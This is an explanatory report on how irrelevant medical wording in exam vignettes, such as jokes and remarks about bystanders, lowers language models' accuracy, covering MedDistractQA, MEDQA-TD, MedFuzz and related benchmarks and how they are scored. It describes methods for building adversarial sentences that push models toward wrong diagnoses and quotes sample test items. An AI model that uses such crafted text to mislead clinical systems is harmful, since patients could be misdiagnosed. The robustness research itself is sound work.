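# How irrelevant medical words affect language models' answers to clinical questions

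## Medical exam questions and irrelevant medical words

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer most medical licensing exam questions correctly. They can still go wrong when someone adds a sentence that contains a medical word but is irrelevant to the patient, such as a joke or a remark about a zodiac sign or a stranger's illness. Software that drafts notes from live consultations can carry a lot of this talk into a patient's record. This was partly why Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*. They added irrelevant sentences to exam questions and named the resulting test MedDistractQA.

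One of their questions concerns a six-year-old boy who has had painful urination for two days and urinates more often than usual. His vital signs are normal, and his urine is cloudy and red. Then comes the added sentence: the patient joked that his favourite mystery novel has a plot "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". The question asks which features the virus behind his illness has. All four options describe a virus with linear genetic material, and they differ in the rest:

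- A. Single-stranded DNA, no envelope
- B. Single-stranded RNA, no envelope
- C. Single-stranded RNA inside an envelope
- D. Double-stranded DNA, no envelope

The right answer is D, and the joke in the question is irrelevant to it. Painful urination and red urine in a child suggest hemorrhagic cystitis, which is bladder inflammation with bleeding. Adenovirus is a well-known cause in children (Khanal, Ghimire and Dhamoon, 2018, *The Repertoire of Adenovirus in Human Disease*). The virus has no envelope (the outer membrane that some viruses have), and its genetic material is linear, double-stranded DNA. The normal vital signs also fit, since the condition usually doesn't cause fever.

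GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, chose A. Its written reply described the joke as a "crucial" hint that the question-setter had planted and that pointed directly to option A. The reply also noted that parvovirus, the virus it linked to option A, does not typically cause urinary infections. This was a good medical reason to reject A, but the model gave the joke more weight.

One reply is not enough to prove that GPT-4o would have picked D without the joke. To test that, researchers have to compare a model's scores on the same questions with and without the added sentences. When Vishwanath and colleagues did this, the added sentences lowered accuracy by 17.9 percentage points in the worst-affected model.

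### MedQA and how a model answers it

MedDistractQA is built from questions in MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a collection of questions from real and mock medical exams. The English part of MedQA follows the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. Some questions ask for a single fact. Others describe a patient in a short vignette, then ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment, the next examination or the mechanism of the disease. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four, so guessing would score about 25%. The best method they tested in 2020 scored 36.7%.

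MedQA is no longer difficult for the leading models. On the April 2026 leaderboard for Vals AI's *MedQA* benchmark, OpenAI's o1 leads with 96.52%, and GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are within 0.2 points of it. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, has archived the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that new results add little information. The company drew 2,000 MedQA questions at random and also ran versions with racial stereotypes added, so its scores are not exactly comparable with results on the 1,273 test questions. Vals AI also notes that some models may have seen the questions in training, since they have been public since 2020.

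The tester gives the model the vignette, the question and the options as one piece of text. A language model scores every possible next word or word fragment, so the quickest way to get an answer is to compare its scores for the letters A, B, C and D and take the highest. The other way is to let the model write out its reasoning first, called a chain of thought, and then have a program find the chosen letter in the text. Vishwanath and colleagues used the second method. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) used both. The choice of method affects accuracy even on clean questions, which have no added sentence. Qwen3-8B, a small model with openly available weights, scored 63.4% on clean MedQA questions by its letter scores and 70.2% when it reasoned in writing.

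A chain of thought can also show how the model interpreted the added sentence, as GPT-4o's reply about the novel did. If GPT-4o had answered only "A", readers could not have told whether the joke or a lack of virology knowledge caused the error.

### What counts as a distracting sentence

The joke about the novel is a distracting sentence. It contains medical wording, it leaves the correct answer as it was, and it asserts nothing false about the patient. (Exam writers use "distractor" for a wrong answer option, and several research papers use the same word for the added text, which makes them confusing to read side by side.)

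MedDistractQA contains two kinds of distracting sentence. GPT-4o was instructed to write both kinds using terms from the wrong options. A nonliteral distracting sentence uses a medical term in a non-medical sense. Vishwanath and colleagues give the example "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer". A bystander distracting sentence gives a medical detail about someone other than the patient. In one such question, a man arrives at the emergency department drowsy, with slurred speech and a smell of alcohol, and his aunt mentions a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed the man with low blood sugar, which was the target option, the wrong option that the distracting sentence was meant to suggest.

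The most important requirement here is that the correct answer stay the same. If an added sentence gives a careful doctor some reason to reconsider, a model that changes its answer may be doing what the doctor would do, so the change doesn't show a failure to ignore irrelevant text. Several well-known medical tests also add text to exam questions. Their results are easy to confuse with those for distracting sentences, but the tests differ in how much reason the added text gives a doctor to reconsider.

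False medical claims can greatly reduce models' accuracy. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) took 10,932 questions from five medical datasets, including MedQA, and wrote plausible falsehoods supporting each wrong option. In their melanoma example, the added text attributes a false treatment threshold to an authority, and the model switches from the correct management to the option the claim supports. With one false claim per question, average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. When a true statement supporting the right option appeared alongside false ones for all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%, although some answers that had been right still became wrong.

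Those losses are much larger than any in MedDistractQA, but they measure the effect of false claims rather than irrelevant words. A fake guideline gives the model false medical information, which might deceive a doctor as well. The mention of the friend's candy can mislead a model without telling it anything false. The two categories overlap slightly, since one of the five types of false claim in MedMisBench draws attention to a salient but irrelevant detail. Even there, the added text is meant to be a false claim that supports a wrong answer.

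Cues that imitate doctors' habits of thought fall in between. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, which adds one of seven stock sentences, filled in with a wrong answer, to each of the 1,273 MedQA test questions. In the sentence for false consensus, the habit of overestimating how far others share one's view, most of the model's colleagues believe the wrong answer is correct. In another, the patient is convinced of it, and in a third, the model recently diagnosed it in someone with similar symptoms. Across the six models tested, the false consensus sentence lowered accuracy the most on average.

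Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and some later ones hold up far better. In *HALF* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini answered 92.46% of the neutral questions correctly and lost only 1.9 points on average when the cues were added. DeepSeek V3 lost about 25 points when the added sentence presented a wrong diagnosis as the one doctors make most frequently in such cases. However, these cues all name a wrong answer and attribute it to somebody's judgement. The opinion of most of one's colleagues is weak evidence, so a model that gives it some weight is making a different mistake from one that confuses a zodiac sign with a tumour.

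The last related study, *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), alters the case itself. One language model rewrote each MedQA question up to five times, stopping if a second model changed its right answer to a wrong one. The first model could add only personal characteristics of the patient, and it had instructions to leave the correct answer unchanged and to appeal only to stereotypes and misconceptions. In the main example, a six-year-old boy has sickle cell disease. The first model added that his parents come from a region where hemoglobin C, another inherited blood variant, is more common, that thalassemia runs in the family, and that a sibling has a form of it. The second model then changed its answer from sickle cell disease to hemoglobin C.

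An edit can change the correct answer despite an instruction to preserve it, and here the added facts concern the patient's own risk. Ness and colleagues concede that the family and regional history raises the chances of the inherited conditions that the wrong options suggest. They maintain that sickle cell disease is still the right answer, which seems fair because the blood smear in the question shows elongated, curved cells. But the sibling is relevant to a doctor in a way that the novel is not. The physicians on the team reviewed only a handful of successful attacks, chosen because they were interesting, so it is hard to say how many of the other edits left the case intact.

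In *MedFuzz*, among the answers that the edits changed, the written reasoning of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mentioned none of the added information in roughly 10 to 20% of cases. It is therefore helpful when GPT-4o openly cites the joke as a reason, but the added sentence may still have influenced a reply that never mentions it.

### Earlier tests outside medicine

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used this method before today's chatbots existed, on programs that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading program correctly answered John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence to the paragraph about a quarterback called Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the program answered Jeff Dean.

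The added sentences lowered the sixteen programs' average F1 score (which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer) from 75.4% to 36.4%. This test tried several added sentences on each program and kept the one that did the most damage. A gentler version added one sentence at random. People scored 89.2% on the gentler version and 92.6% on the original paragraphs, so the sentences had little effect on human readers. Jia and Liang concluded that the programs could not tell a sentence that answers a question from one that merely shares words with it. That explanation would also fit the question about the boy and his novel well, since A is the only option that contains the exact phrase "single-stranded DNA".

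In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school mathematics problems that at least one of their methods could solve and added one irrelevant sentence at a time. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. Adding the age of Claire's father 20 years ago does not change the answer. Of the problems that the models first solved with standard prompts, they still solved no more than 18% consistently across every kind of irrelevant sentence.

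This way of counting is strict, because a single error among the versions tested makes the whole problem count as failed. The full set has 58,052 altered problems, or about 580 for each original. The number of errors depended on how many words the irrelevant sentence shared with the original problem, but the size of the irrelevant numbers made no notable difference. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues later found losses of up to 65% when they added statements irrelevant to the calculation to school mathematics problems, according to Vishwanath and colleagues.

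Irrelevant details can still mislead models that reason step by step, even though each step offers a chance to notice that a detail is useless. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated mathematics problems from diagrams of their logical steps, so that they could control exactly where irrelevant material appeared. This material affected both the models' choice of steps and the arithmetic within them. An irrelevant detail can therefore lead a model to choose a wrong step early in its reasoning, and careful work afterwards won't necessarily correct the mistake.

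*Lost in the Noise* (2026) extends the test to eleven tasks, including science questions, document search and the use of software tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged 77.8% on the clean versions. Its average fell to 70.8% with random documents, 62.5% with random chat history, and 48.0% with "hard negatives", passages that resemble relevant material but don't help. The effect varied widely by task. On competition mathematics, hard negatives lowered the model's score by less than five points. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, random documents lowered it by three points, and hard negatives lowered it from 84.0% to 33.0%.

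## How the test questions are built, checked and scored

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the added text, as the gap between random and closely related documents in *Lost in the Noise* suggests. Of the two main medical tests, MedDistractQA adds one sentence based on a random wrong option. The other, MEDQA-TD (MedQA with Targeted Distractors), which Hong and colleagues released in October 2026, adds whichever of 24 candidate sentences for each question most harms a reference model's performance.

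### MedDistractQA: a sentence from a random wrong option

To make a MedDistractQA question, Vishwanath and colleagues extracted clinical concepts, such as diseases and procedures, from the wrong options of a MedQA question. They did not use the correct option, because a sentence containing its term could hint at the answer. They then picked one wrong option at random and had GPT-4o write a short nonliteral or bystander sentence using its term. They told GPT-4o to make the sentence sound natural and have no clinical value.

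The sentence then went into the test item, just before the final question in the published examples. It adds about 18 words to a vignette that averages 100 words, by Hong and colleagues' count. Vishwanath and colleagues used the same prompt template with and without the sentence, so the two versions a model receives differ only in that sentence.

In the bystander example about the aunt's friend with low blood sugar, the patient is a drowsy 46-year-old man found on the floor in front of his apartment. He slurs his speech, smells of alcohol, walks unsteadily and has weak reflexes, but his pulse, breathing, blood pressure and pupils are normal. His blood alcohol concentration is 0.04%. The answer options are hypoglycemia (low blood sugar) and intoxication with ethanol, cannabis or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. Benzodiazepines fit the findings best, because 0.04% is half the usual American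 driving limit and too low to explain his condition.

The term here is "hypoglycemia." The sentence about the friend and her candy mentions only low blood sugar, so it shares a concept with the option but no words.

In its wrong answer, GPT-4o reasonably treated the low alcohol level as evidence against ethanol intoxication, but it also cited the candy as support for hypoglycemia. The vignette doesn't give the man's blood sugar, which a doctor would measure in any drowsy patient, so GPT-4o might have given the same wrong answer to the question without the irrelevant wording.

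### MEDQA-TD: the most damaging of 24 candidates

In MedDistractQA, chance determines how tempting the sentence is. The wrong option is picked at random and may be one that no model would choose, or GPT-4o may write a sentence that barely suggests it. Hong and colleagues wanted to know which wrong option each sentence was meant to favour, and they wanted the sentences to be hard to ignore.

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the sentences. For each question and sentence type, it wrote eight candidates per wrong option, or 24 in all. The bystander prompt reuses the MedDistractQA template. The nonliteral prompt requires each sentence to begin with "The patient said that" or "The patient joked that" and to describe something non-medical.

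GPT-OSS-120B then filtered the candidate sentences. For each one, it had to name the answer options that the sentence brought to mind, without solving the medical question. It did this twice, once with the options listed from A to D and once from D to A, in case the order affected its answers. A candidate passed if both replies named either the intended wrong option alone or several wrong options, and neither named the correct one. If a nonliteral candidate failed, Hong and colleagues had it rewritten up to twice. They did not have failed bystander candidates rewritten. In 14 test cases, no candidate passed because the wrong options were single letters, numbers or similar, so they used a stock sentence instead.

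The last step was to choose among the candidates that passed. GPT-OSS-120B, now serving as the reference model, answered the question once with each candidate in place, and Hong and colleagues read its scores for the four letters before it wrote any reasoning. If some candidates turned a right answer into a wrong one, only those stayed in the running. The winner was the candidate with the largest value of

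p_o(c) − p_g(c)

Here c is the candidate sentence, g is the correct option and o is any wrong option. The term p_o(c) is the wrong option's log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it when the question includes c, and p_g(c) is the same for the correct option. The difference between the two is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. If the wrong option has a probability of 60% and the correct one has 20%, the ratio is three and the margin is about 1.1. If the percentages are swapped, the margin is about −1.1. A positive margin means that the reference model gives some wrong option a higher probability than the correct one.

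The wrong option with the largest margin may not be the target. A sentence written to suggest option B can succeed by making option C more probable than the correct answer. Hong and colleagues accept this because they treat any wrong answer as a failure. But counting only the answers that match the target can miss some of the errors a sentence causes.

GPT-OSS-120B was chosen partly because it answers 91.4% of the clean questions correctly when it reasons, so its wrong answers usually reflect the added sentence and not a gap in medical knowledge. This is only partly reassuring, because the selection used scores from before any reasoning, when the gaps in a model's knowledge are often larger than its best result suggests.

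### Why MEDQA-TD is a stress test

Keeping the worst of many candidate sentences makes a large drop more likely, even if most of them are harmless. If each sentence had a 5% chance of making the reference model answer wrongly, independently of the others, at least one of 24 would do so on about 71% of questions. Real candidates for the same question resemble one another, so the true effect of selection is smaller.

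Hong and colleagues measured the effect of selection on two models that were not used in the selection, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a small model from Meta with open weights) and Qwen3-8B. They compared three versions of the test: a random candidate, a random candidate for the selected target, and the selected candidate. Choosing the target lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points, and choosing the wording lowered it by a further 3.5 to 6.1 points. Together the two choices account for roughly 7 to 12 points, while these models' full drops on MEDQA-TD range from about 20 to 32 points, so a random candidate would still lower accuracy considerably. The added sentence also sits at the end of the vignette, the most damaging of the three positions they tried.

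A stress test like this produces many errors, which makes it useful for studying how a model goes wrong and whether a remedy works. It doesn't measure how often a model would err in ordinary use. That would depend on how often real notes contain a remark that matches a tempting wrong diagnosis, which neither medical test measures. MedDistractQA is closer to an average case because nobody selected its sentences for causing errors, but every question contains a sentence derived from a wrong answer, which isn't typical of conversation in a clinic. Safrai, Azaria and colleagues (2024), in *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT's medical counsel?*, tested a more everyday distraction by mixing USMLE questions with small talk.

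### Checking that the correct answer stays the same

Both sets rely on language models to write irrelevant text when instructed, and the models can fail in ways that are easy to miss. Hong and colleagues' nonliteral prompt includes two jokes as examples of what to avoid. In one, the patient jokes that the office coffee could raise levels of LH, a reproductive hormone, faster than a workout, which is a claim about the body even if nobody takes it seriously. In the other, she jokes that her coffee fails a hearing test because the espresso sounds louder in her left ear than in her right, which could reasonably make a doctor wonder about her hearing.

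Two PhD students reviewed 100 randomly chosen MEDQA-TD questions, 50 with each type of added sentence. Both work on clinical cohort studies in a geriatric epidemiology laboratory, and neither had helped to build the test. Each independently judged whether the added sentence changed the correct option and whether a clinician would use it as evidence.

Neither reviewer answered yes to either question for any of the 100 cases. On the use of the sentence as evidence, one reviewer answered "possibly" for one case and the other for four, including that one, so they agreed on 97 of the 100. Hong and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.97 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that suits ratings where nearly all the answers are the same. The more familiar measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is about 95% here because both reviewers almost always said no. Kappa would therefore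 be only about 0.39, despite the near-total agreement.

Although the sample of 100 contained no changed answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the usual calculation, or some 75 of the 2,546 questions in the two test sets. That many faulty questions could explain only a small part of drops of 20 points or more. The reviewers' expertise is a more serious weakness. Hong and colleagues do not say that either reviewer is a doctor, and an epidemiologist could miss a subtle clue in a cardiology or obstetrics question.

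Vishwanath and colleagues do not report having anyone check that the correct answers in MedDistractQA stayed the same. They call the sentences "comically irrelevant" to the diagnosis, and the published examples fit that description, but some of the others may contain the kind of mistake that Hong and colleagues' prompt warns against. If so, the test would penalise a model for sensibly changing its answer. The scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* found that clinicians helped both to design and to assess some medical robustness tests, but did only one of these for others.

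### Accuracy drops, flips and target-wrong answers

The accuracy drop is a model's accuracy on the clean questions minus its accuracy on the same questions with added sentences. It is a difference in percentage points, though papers often report it with a plain percent sign. The distinction between percentage points and percent matters most for weaker models. For example, a model that falls from 60% to 40% drops 20 points but loses a third of its correct answers.

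Vishwanath and colleagues took the answers from each model's chain of thought. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's wording, to zero wherever possible. OpenAI's reasoning models don't allow this, so they ran at their default settings, and some of their answers may have changed by chance between the clean and altered versions of a question.

Hong and colleagues avoided this randomness in their main results by using letter scores. They prompted the model for a rationale and then an answer, but supplied an empty rationale themselves, so the model had to answer without first reasoning in writing. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with those from MedDistractQA's original evaluation.

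Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrates how much an accuracy drop leaves out. By its letter scores, it answered 61.7% of the 1,273 clean questions correctly, and 39.2% once each had a nonliteral sentence from MEDQA-TD. The drop is 22.5 points. Hong and colleagues also report that it answered 472 questions correctly in both versions, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Right with the sentence | Wrong with the sentence | Total |
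|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 472 | 314 | 786 |
| Wrong when clean | 27 | 460 | 487 |
| Total | 499 | 774 | 1,273 |

Here, a flip is a question whose answer went from right to wrong, and a reverse flip is one whose answer went from wrong to right. The top row has 314 flips and 27 reverse flips. (Hong and colleagues' analysis of flips includes only the 312 in which they located the added sentence.) The accuracy drop is the number of flips minus the number of reverse flips, divided by the number of questions. For the top row, that is (314 − 27) / 1,273, or 22.5%.

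The 22.5-point drop slightly understates the damage because some answers changed from wrong to right. The choice of denominator makes a bigger difference. A model can only lose answers it had right, and Llama lost 314 of 786, or 40%. This figure is probably more informative than the 22.5-point drop for someone who relies on the model's correct answers. It is also a fairer way to compare strong and weak models, since a weak model has fewer correct answers to lose.

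Neither figure shows which wrong answers the model chose, so researchers also count target-wrong answers. With the nonliteral sentences, Llama picked the target option in 583 of 1,273 answers (45.8%). It picked the same options on 17.4% of the clean questions, which is the baseline because Llama would have chosen some of the targets without any added sentence. If its clean errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the baseline would have been about 13%. The selection procedure therefore seems to favour wrong options that Llama was already more likely to pick.

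Of the 583 target-wrong answers, 193 were the same on the clean question and 390 were new. Llama had only 314 flips, so at most 314 of the new target-wrong answers can come from questions it had previously answered correctly. In at least 76 cases, it must have moved from one wrong option to another. These changes don't affect accuracy, but they are as much an effect of the joke as the flips are. Adding the flips, the reverse flips and these 76 cases gives at least 417 changed answers, about a third of the test.

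Most of the new errors probably reflect what the added sentences suggest, rather than a general disturbance from extra text. The target's share of Llama's wrong answers rose from about 46% to 75%. If any extra sentence could disturb the model slightly and tip a few close decisions, the new errors should be scattered over the wrong options, and a red herring sentence, which matches no option, should do similar harm.

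### Telling a real drop from chance

A model's score would rarely be identical on two versions of a test, even if the added sentences had no systematic effect, so researchers have to judge whether a drop is larger than chance would produce. Paired methods are appropriate because they compare each question with its own altered version. An unpaired method would treat the two scores as if they came from different exams, ignoring that difficult questions tend to be difficult in both versions.

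McNemar's test uses only the questions whose result changed. If the added sentences had no effect on accuracy, a changed result would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The exact version of the test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A fair coin would split Llama's 341 changed results about 170 each way. The actual split was 314 to 27, and the chance of a fair coin giving one that uneven is practically zero.

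The test is more informative when the drop is small. Suppose two models each lose a net 25 answers on 1,273 questions, a drop of two percentage points. The first has 30 flips and 5 reverse flips, and the second has 200 flips and 175 reverse flips. If flips and reverse flips were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 45,000 tries for the first model and about once in five for the second. The same drop therefore reflects a small but consistent effect in the first model and mostly unstable answers in the second.

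McNemar's test does not show how large the drop might really be. Vishwanath and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a standard error, which measures how far the drop would typically vary from one sample of questions to another:

SE = 100 × √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2(p₁₂ − p₁p₂)] / n )

Here p₁ is the share of correct answers on the clean questions, p₂ is the share of correct answers with the added sentences, p₁₂ is the share of questions answered correctly in both versions, and n is the number of questions. The last part of the numerator accounts for the pairing. With Llama's figures (0.617, 0.392, 0.371 and 1,273), the standard error is 1.3 points, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 20 to 25 points. Without the correction for pairing, the standard error would be 1.9 points.

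Hong and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. They draw 1,273 questions at random from the 1,273 in the test, allowing repeats, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each drawn question keeps both of its results, which preserves the pairing. They calculate the difference in accuracy for this sample and repeat the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. For a simple drop in accuracy on this many questions, the bootstrap should give nearly the same interval as the formula, but it also works for measures that have no convenient formula.

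All three methods account only for chance in which questions are on the test. Each MEDQA-TD question comes with one sentence of each type, chosen by one reference model, so the results could differ with other sentences even if the interval is narrow.

Comparisons between groups of models need a different kind of test, because each data point is a model rather than a question, and there are far fewer models than questions. Vishwanath and colleagues had 18 general models with open weights, eight proprietary models and only three medical ones. They compared the groups' average drops with Welch's t-test, which allows for groups of different size and spread. They then converted the results to one-tailed p-values, which count only differences in the predicted direction. This halves the p-value when the observed difference is in that direction, making significance easier to reach. With only three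 medical models, a non-significant result is little evidence for or against a difference between the groups.

### Measuring reliance on shared words

A drop in accuracy cannot show how much a model relies on keyword overlap, because this reliance can also produce right answers. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) introduces a score for it called HEUR, short for heuristic. The paper uses non-medical tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another when the two share most or all of their words. A model that only matches words will say that "The banker saw the actor" follows from "The banker near the judge saw the actor", which is correct. It will also say that "The lawyer visited the doctors" follows from "The doctors visited the lawyer", which is wrong.

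HEUR is the accuracy on pairs where shared words lead to the right answer minus the accuracy on pairs where they lead to the wrong one. A high score means heavy reliance on shared words. After one pass through its training examples, a small version of Google's BERT scored 97.3% on the helpful pairs and 3.6% on the misleading ones, a HEUR of 93.7. After six passes, HEUR fell to 18.5. Accuracy on the ordinary test rose only from 83.8% to 84.5%, so it didn't reveal the change.

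For medical questions, the equivalent is accuracy when keyword overlap favours the correct option minus accuracy when it favours a wrong one. The two groups of questions might differ in difficulty for other reasons, which would distort the result. Hong and colleagues also made a version of the MEDQA-TD questions in which the added sentence points to the correct option, which allows a cleaner comparison. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73.8% with nonliteral sentences of this kind, 39.2% with the misleading ones and 61.7% on clean questions.

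The gap of 34.6 points is a rough counterpart to HEUR. It is not quite symmetrical, because Hong and colleagues drew the helpful sentences at random but chose the misleading ones to do the most damage. The 12-point gain is as much a fault as the loss, since a joke that contains no information about the patient should not improve a model's diagnosis.

The definition of overlap also affects the score. Bandel and colleagues divide the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the shorter text. In the example of the aunt's friend and her candy, this method would find no overlap with the option "hypoglycemia", although GPT-4o connected the two. A medical version therefore has to match concepts as well as words, and someone has to decide which concepts count as the same.

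### Scoring several versions of the same question

A model may answer a question correctly when one distracting sentence is added and wrongly when another is. An average over many sentences can hide this, so some researchers count only the questions that a model gets right in every version. Shi and colleagues did so in their mathematics test. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into two measures for medical exams. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all versions, and ReCon is the share that it answers the same way in all versions, whether right or wrong.

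ReMedQA has seven versions of each question, and none of them contains a distracting sentence. One is the original, one moves the correct answer to position D, one removes the option letters, and one replaces the letters with Roman numerals. Another replaces the correct answer with "None of the provided options", another requires the model to select the three incorrect options, and the last removes the options so that the model has to answer in its own words.

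OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% accuracy over the variants, but its ReAcc was 58.0% and its ReCon 62.8%. ReAcc is much lower than the average partly because it counts a question only if all seven versions are answered correctly. If the model's errors had been independent across versions, it would have answered all seven correctly only about 31% of the time. Its errors were therefore concentrated on the same questions, presumably ones that were difficult for it in any form. The much weaker Llama-3-8B had a ReAcc of 8.9% and a ReCon of 17.3%, so about half of its consistent answers were wrong, which is why ReCon should not be used alone as a measure of quality.

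Both measures can also be used with distracting sentences. If each question had two versions, clean and nonliteral, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would have a ReAcc of 37.1%, because it answered 472 questions correctly in both. This is lower than its 39.2% accuracy with the sentences because ReAcc excludes the 27 reverse flips, which the model answered correctly only with the sentences. Adding a bystander version, or several jokes per question, could lower ReAcc further but not raise it. ReAcc scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number and kind of versions.

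ReMedQA's scores also reflect difficulties that have little to do with distraction. When a model changed its answer in only one of the seven versions, it was usually the version that removed the correct option, asked for the incorrect options, or posed an open question. Scoring the open question also introduces errors, because another language model has to match the free answer to one of the original options. Cocchieri and colleagues found that this matching agreed with human judgement in 95.5% of 300 sampled cases. If no option clearly matched, a second model judged whether the answer was still medically correct. A medical expert reviewed 200 of these judgements and considered about 81% of them fully correct.

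## How far accuracy falls, and in which models

All 29 models that Vishwanath and colleagues tested on MedDistractQA scored lower when the questions contained distracting sentences. The drops ranged from 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points with nonliteral sentences and from 1.3 to 17.9 points with bystander sentences.

Proprietary models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, lost much less accuracy than open ones. They lost an average of 3.8 percentage points with nonliteral sentences and 3.7 with bystander sentences, while general models with open weights lost 10.9 and 10.6. On a test of 1,273 questions, a drop of 3.8 points means about 48 fewer correct answers, and a drop of 10.9 means about 139 fewer. The gap between the two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001 for both sentence types). The three open medical models lost 10.0 and 9.0 points, nearly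 as much as the general open models, but with so few models the evidence that they differ from the proprietary ones is weaker (p = 0.04 and 0.07).

The losses also varied with the skill a question tests and the part of medicine it concerns, as classified by OpenAI's o3-mini. On average, accuracy fell by 10.1 points both on questions about diagnosis and on questions about scientific facts. Among the parts of medicine, accuracy fell most on questions about the respiratory system, by 11.0 points. It rose by 1.4 points on questions about health systems and patient safety, and by 2.2 points on questions about legal and ethical issues.

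An irrelevant sentence is unlikely to improve answers to medical ethics questions, so these small gains are probably due to chance. Models may also be harder to distract on ethics questions because the wrong options are often actions, such as informing a relative, which give GPT-4o fewer medical words to build a distracting sentence from.

### Neurosurgery board questions

*Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) used a more specialised test than MedQA, drawn from the question bank that neurosurgery residents use to prepare for their written board exam. The Congress of Neurological Surgeons supplied 3,965 questions, and 2,904 remained after those with images or other material were removed, more than twice as many as in the MedQA test set. GPT-4o again wrote the distracting sentences, all of them nonliteral.

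All 28 models lost accuracy. The drops ranged from 5.6 to 20.4 points among the 19 general open models and from 1.4 to 6.7 points among the six proprietary ones. The pattern is similar to that on MedDistractQA, although these questions are different and more specialised.

Six of the 28 models passed the exam on the clean questions, and one of those six failed after the distracting sentences were added. Whether a drop in accuracy makes a model fail depends mainly on how close it was to the pass mark. The best models scored more than 15% above the mark on clean questions, so they could lose a few points and still pass.

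The general open models lost significantly more accuracy on neuropathology than on six of the exam's other sections. Neuropathology was one of the three sections that the 28 models answered best without distracting sentences. High accuracy on a subject therefore did not protect the open models, although accuracy can also fall further when it starts higher. The proprietary models did not show this larger drop on neuropathology.

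### Open models on both MedQA-based tests

Hong and colleagues ran the same open models on MedDistractQA and on MEDQA-TD, whose added sentences are designed to lower accuracy. The table lists the models in order of their accuracy on clean questions. Each score with added sentences is the average for the two sentence types, with the drop in points in brackets. The last column gives the net share of right answers that each model lost on MEDQA-TD, calculated as the drop divided by the clean accuracy.

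| Model | Clean MedQA (%) | MedDistractQA (%) | MEDQA-TD (%) | Right answers lost on MEDQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 77.5 | 70.0 (−7.5) | 57.0 (−20.5) | 26% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 74.6 | 65.5 (−9.1) | 55.1 (−19.5) | 26% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 73.3 | 65.2 (−8.1) | 51.9 (−21.4) | 29% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 70.9 | 63.4 (−7.5) | 50.7 (−20.3) | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 63.4 | 50.3 (−13.1) | 33.7 (−29.7) | 47% |
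| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.7 | 54.5 (−7.2) | 40.7 (−21.1) | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.0 | 49.7 (−10.3) | 36.2 (−23.8) | 40% |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 58.4 | 46.3 (−12.1) | 31.5 (−27.0) | 46% |
| Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct | 51.5 | 39.4 (−12.1) | 29.1 (−22.4) | 43% |

The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The nine rows describe eight models because Qwen3-8B appears twice, once with its thinking mode on and once with it off. In thinking mode, it reasons at length before it answers. Hong and colleagues took written answers from Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and from HuatuoGPT-o1, and used letter scores for the rest.

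The nine drops in accuracy on MedDistractQA average 9.7 points, close to the 10.9 and 10.6 that Vishwanath and colleagues found for general open models in the original study. The results agree even though most of the models here answered without writing out their reasoning.

On MEDQA-TD the drops are roughly two to three times as large, ranging from 19.2 to 27.0 points with nonliteral sentences and from 19.2 to 32.4 points with bystander sentences. Qwen3-8B with thinking off had the largest drop. Its accuracy with bystander sentences was 31.0%, six points above guessing, and it picked the target option in 59.5% of its answers, up from 17.7% on the clean questions.

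Bystander sentences can make a model do worse than random guessing. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a weaker model that Hong and colleagues used in a separate part of the study, scored 42.4% on clean questions and 16.4% with bystander sentences. Accuracy can fall below chance because a model that follows the added sentence systematically picks a wrong option, while a random guess is sometimes right.

### Narrative distraction

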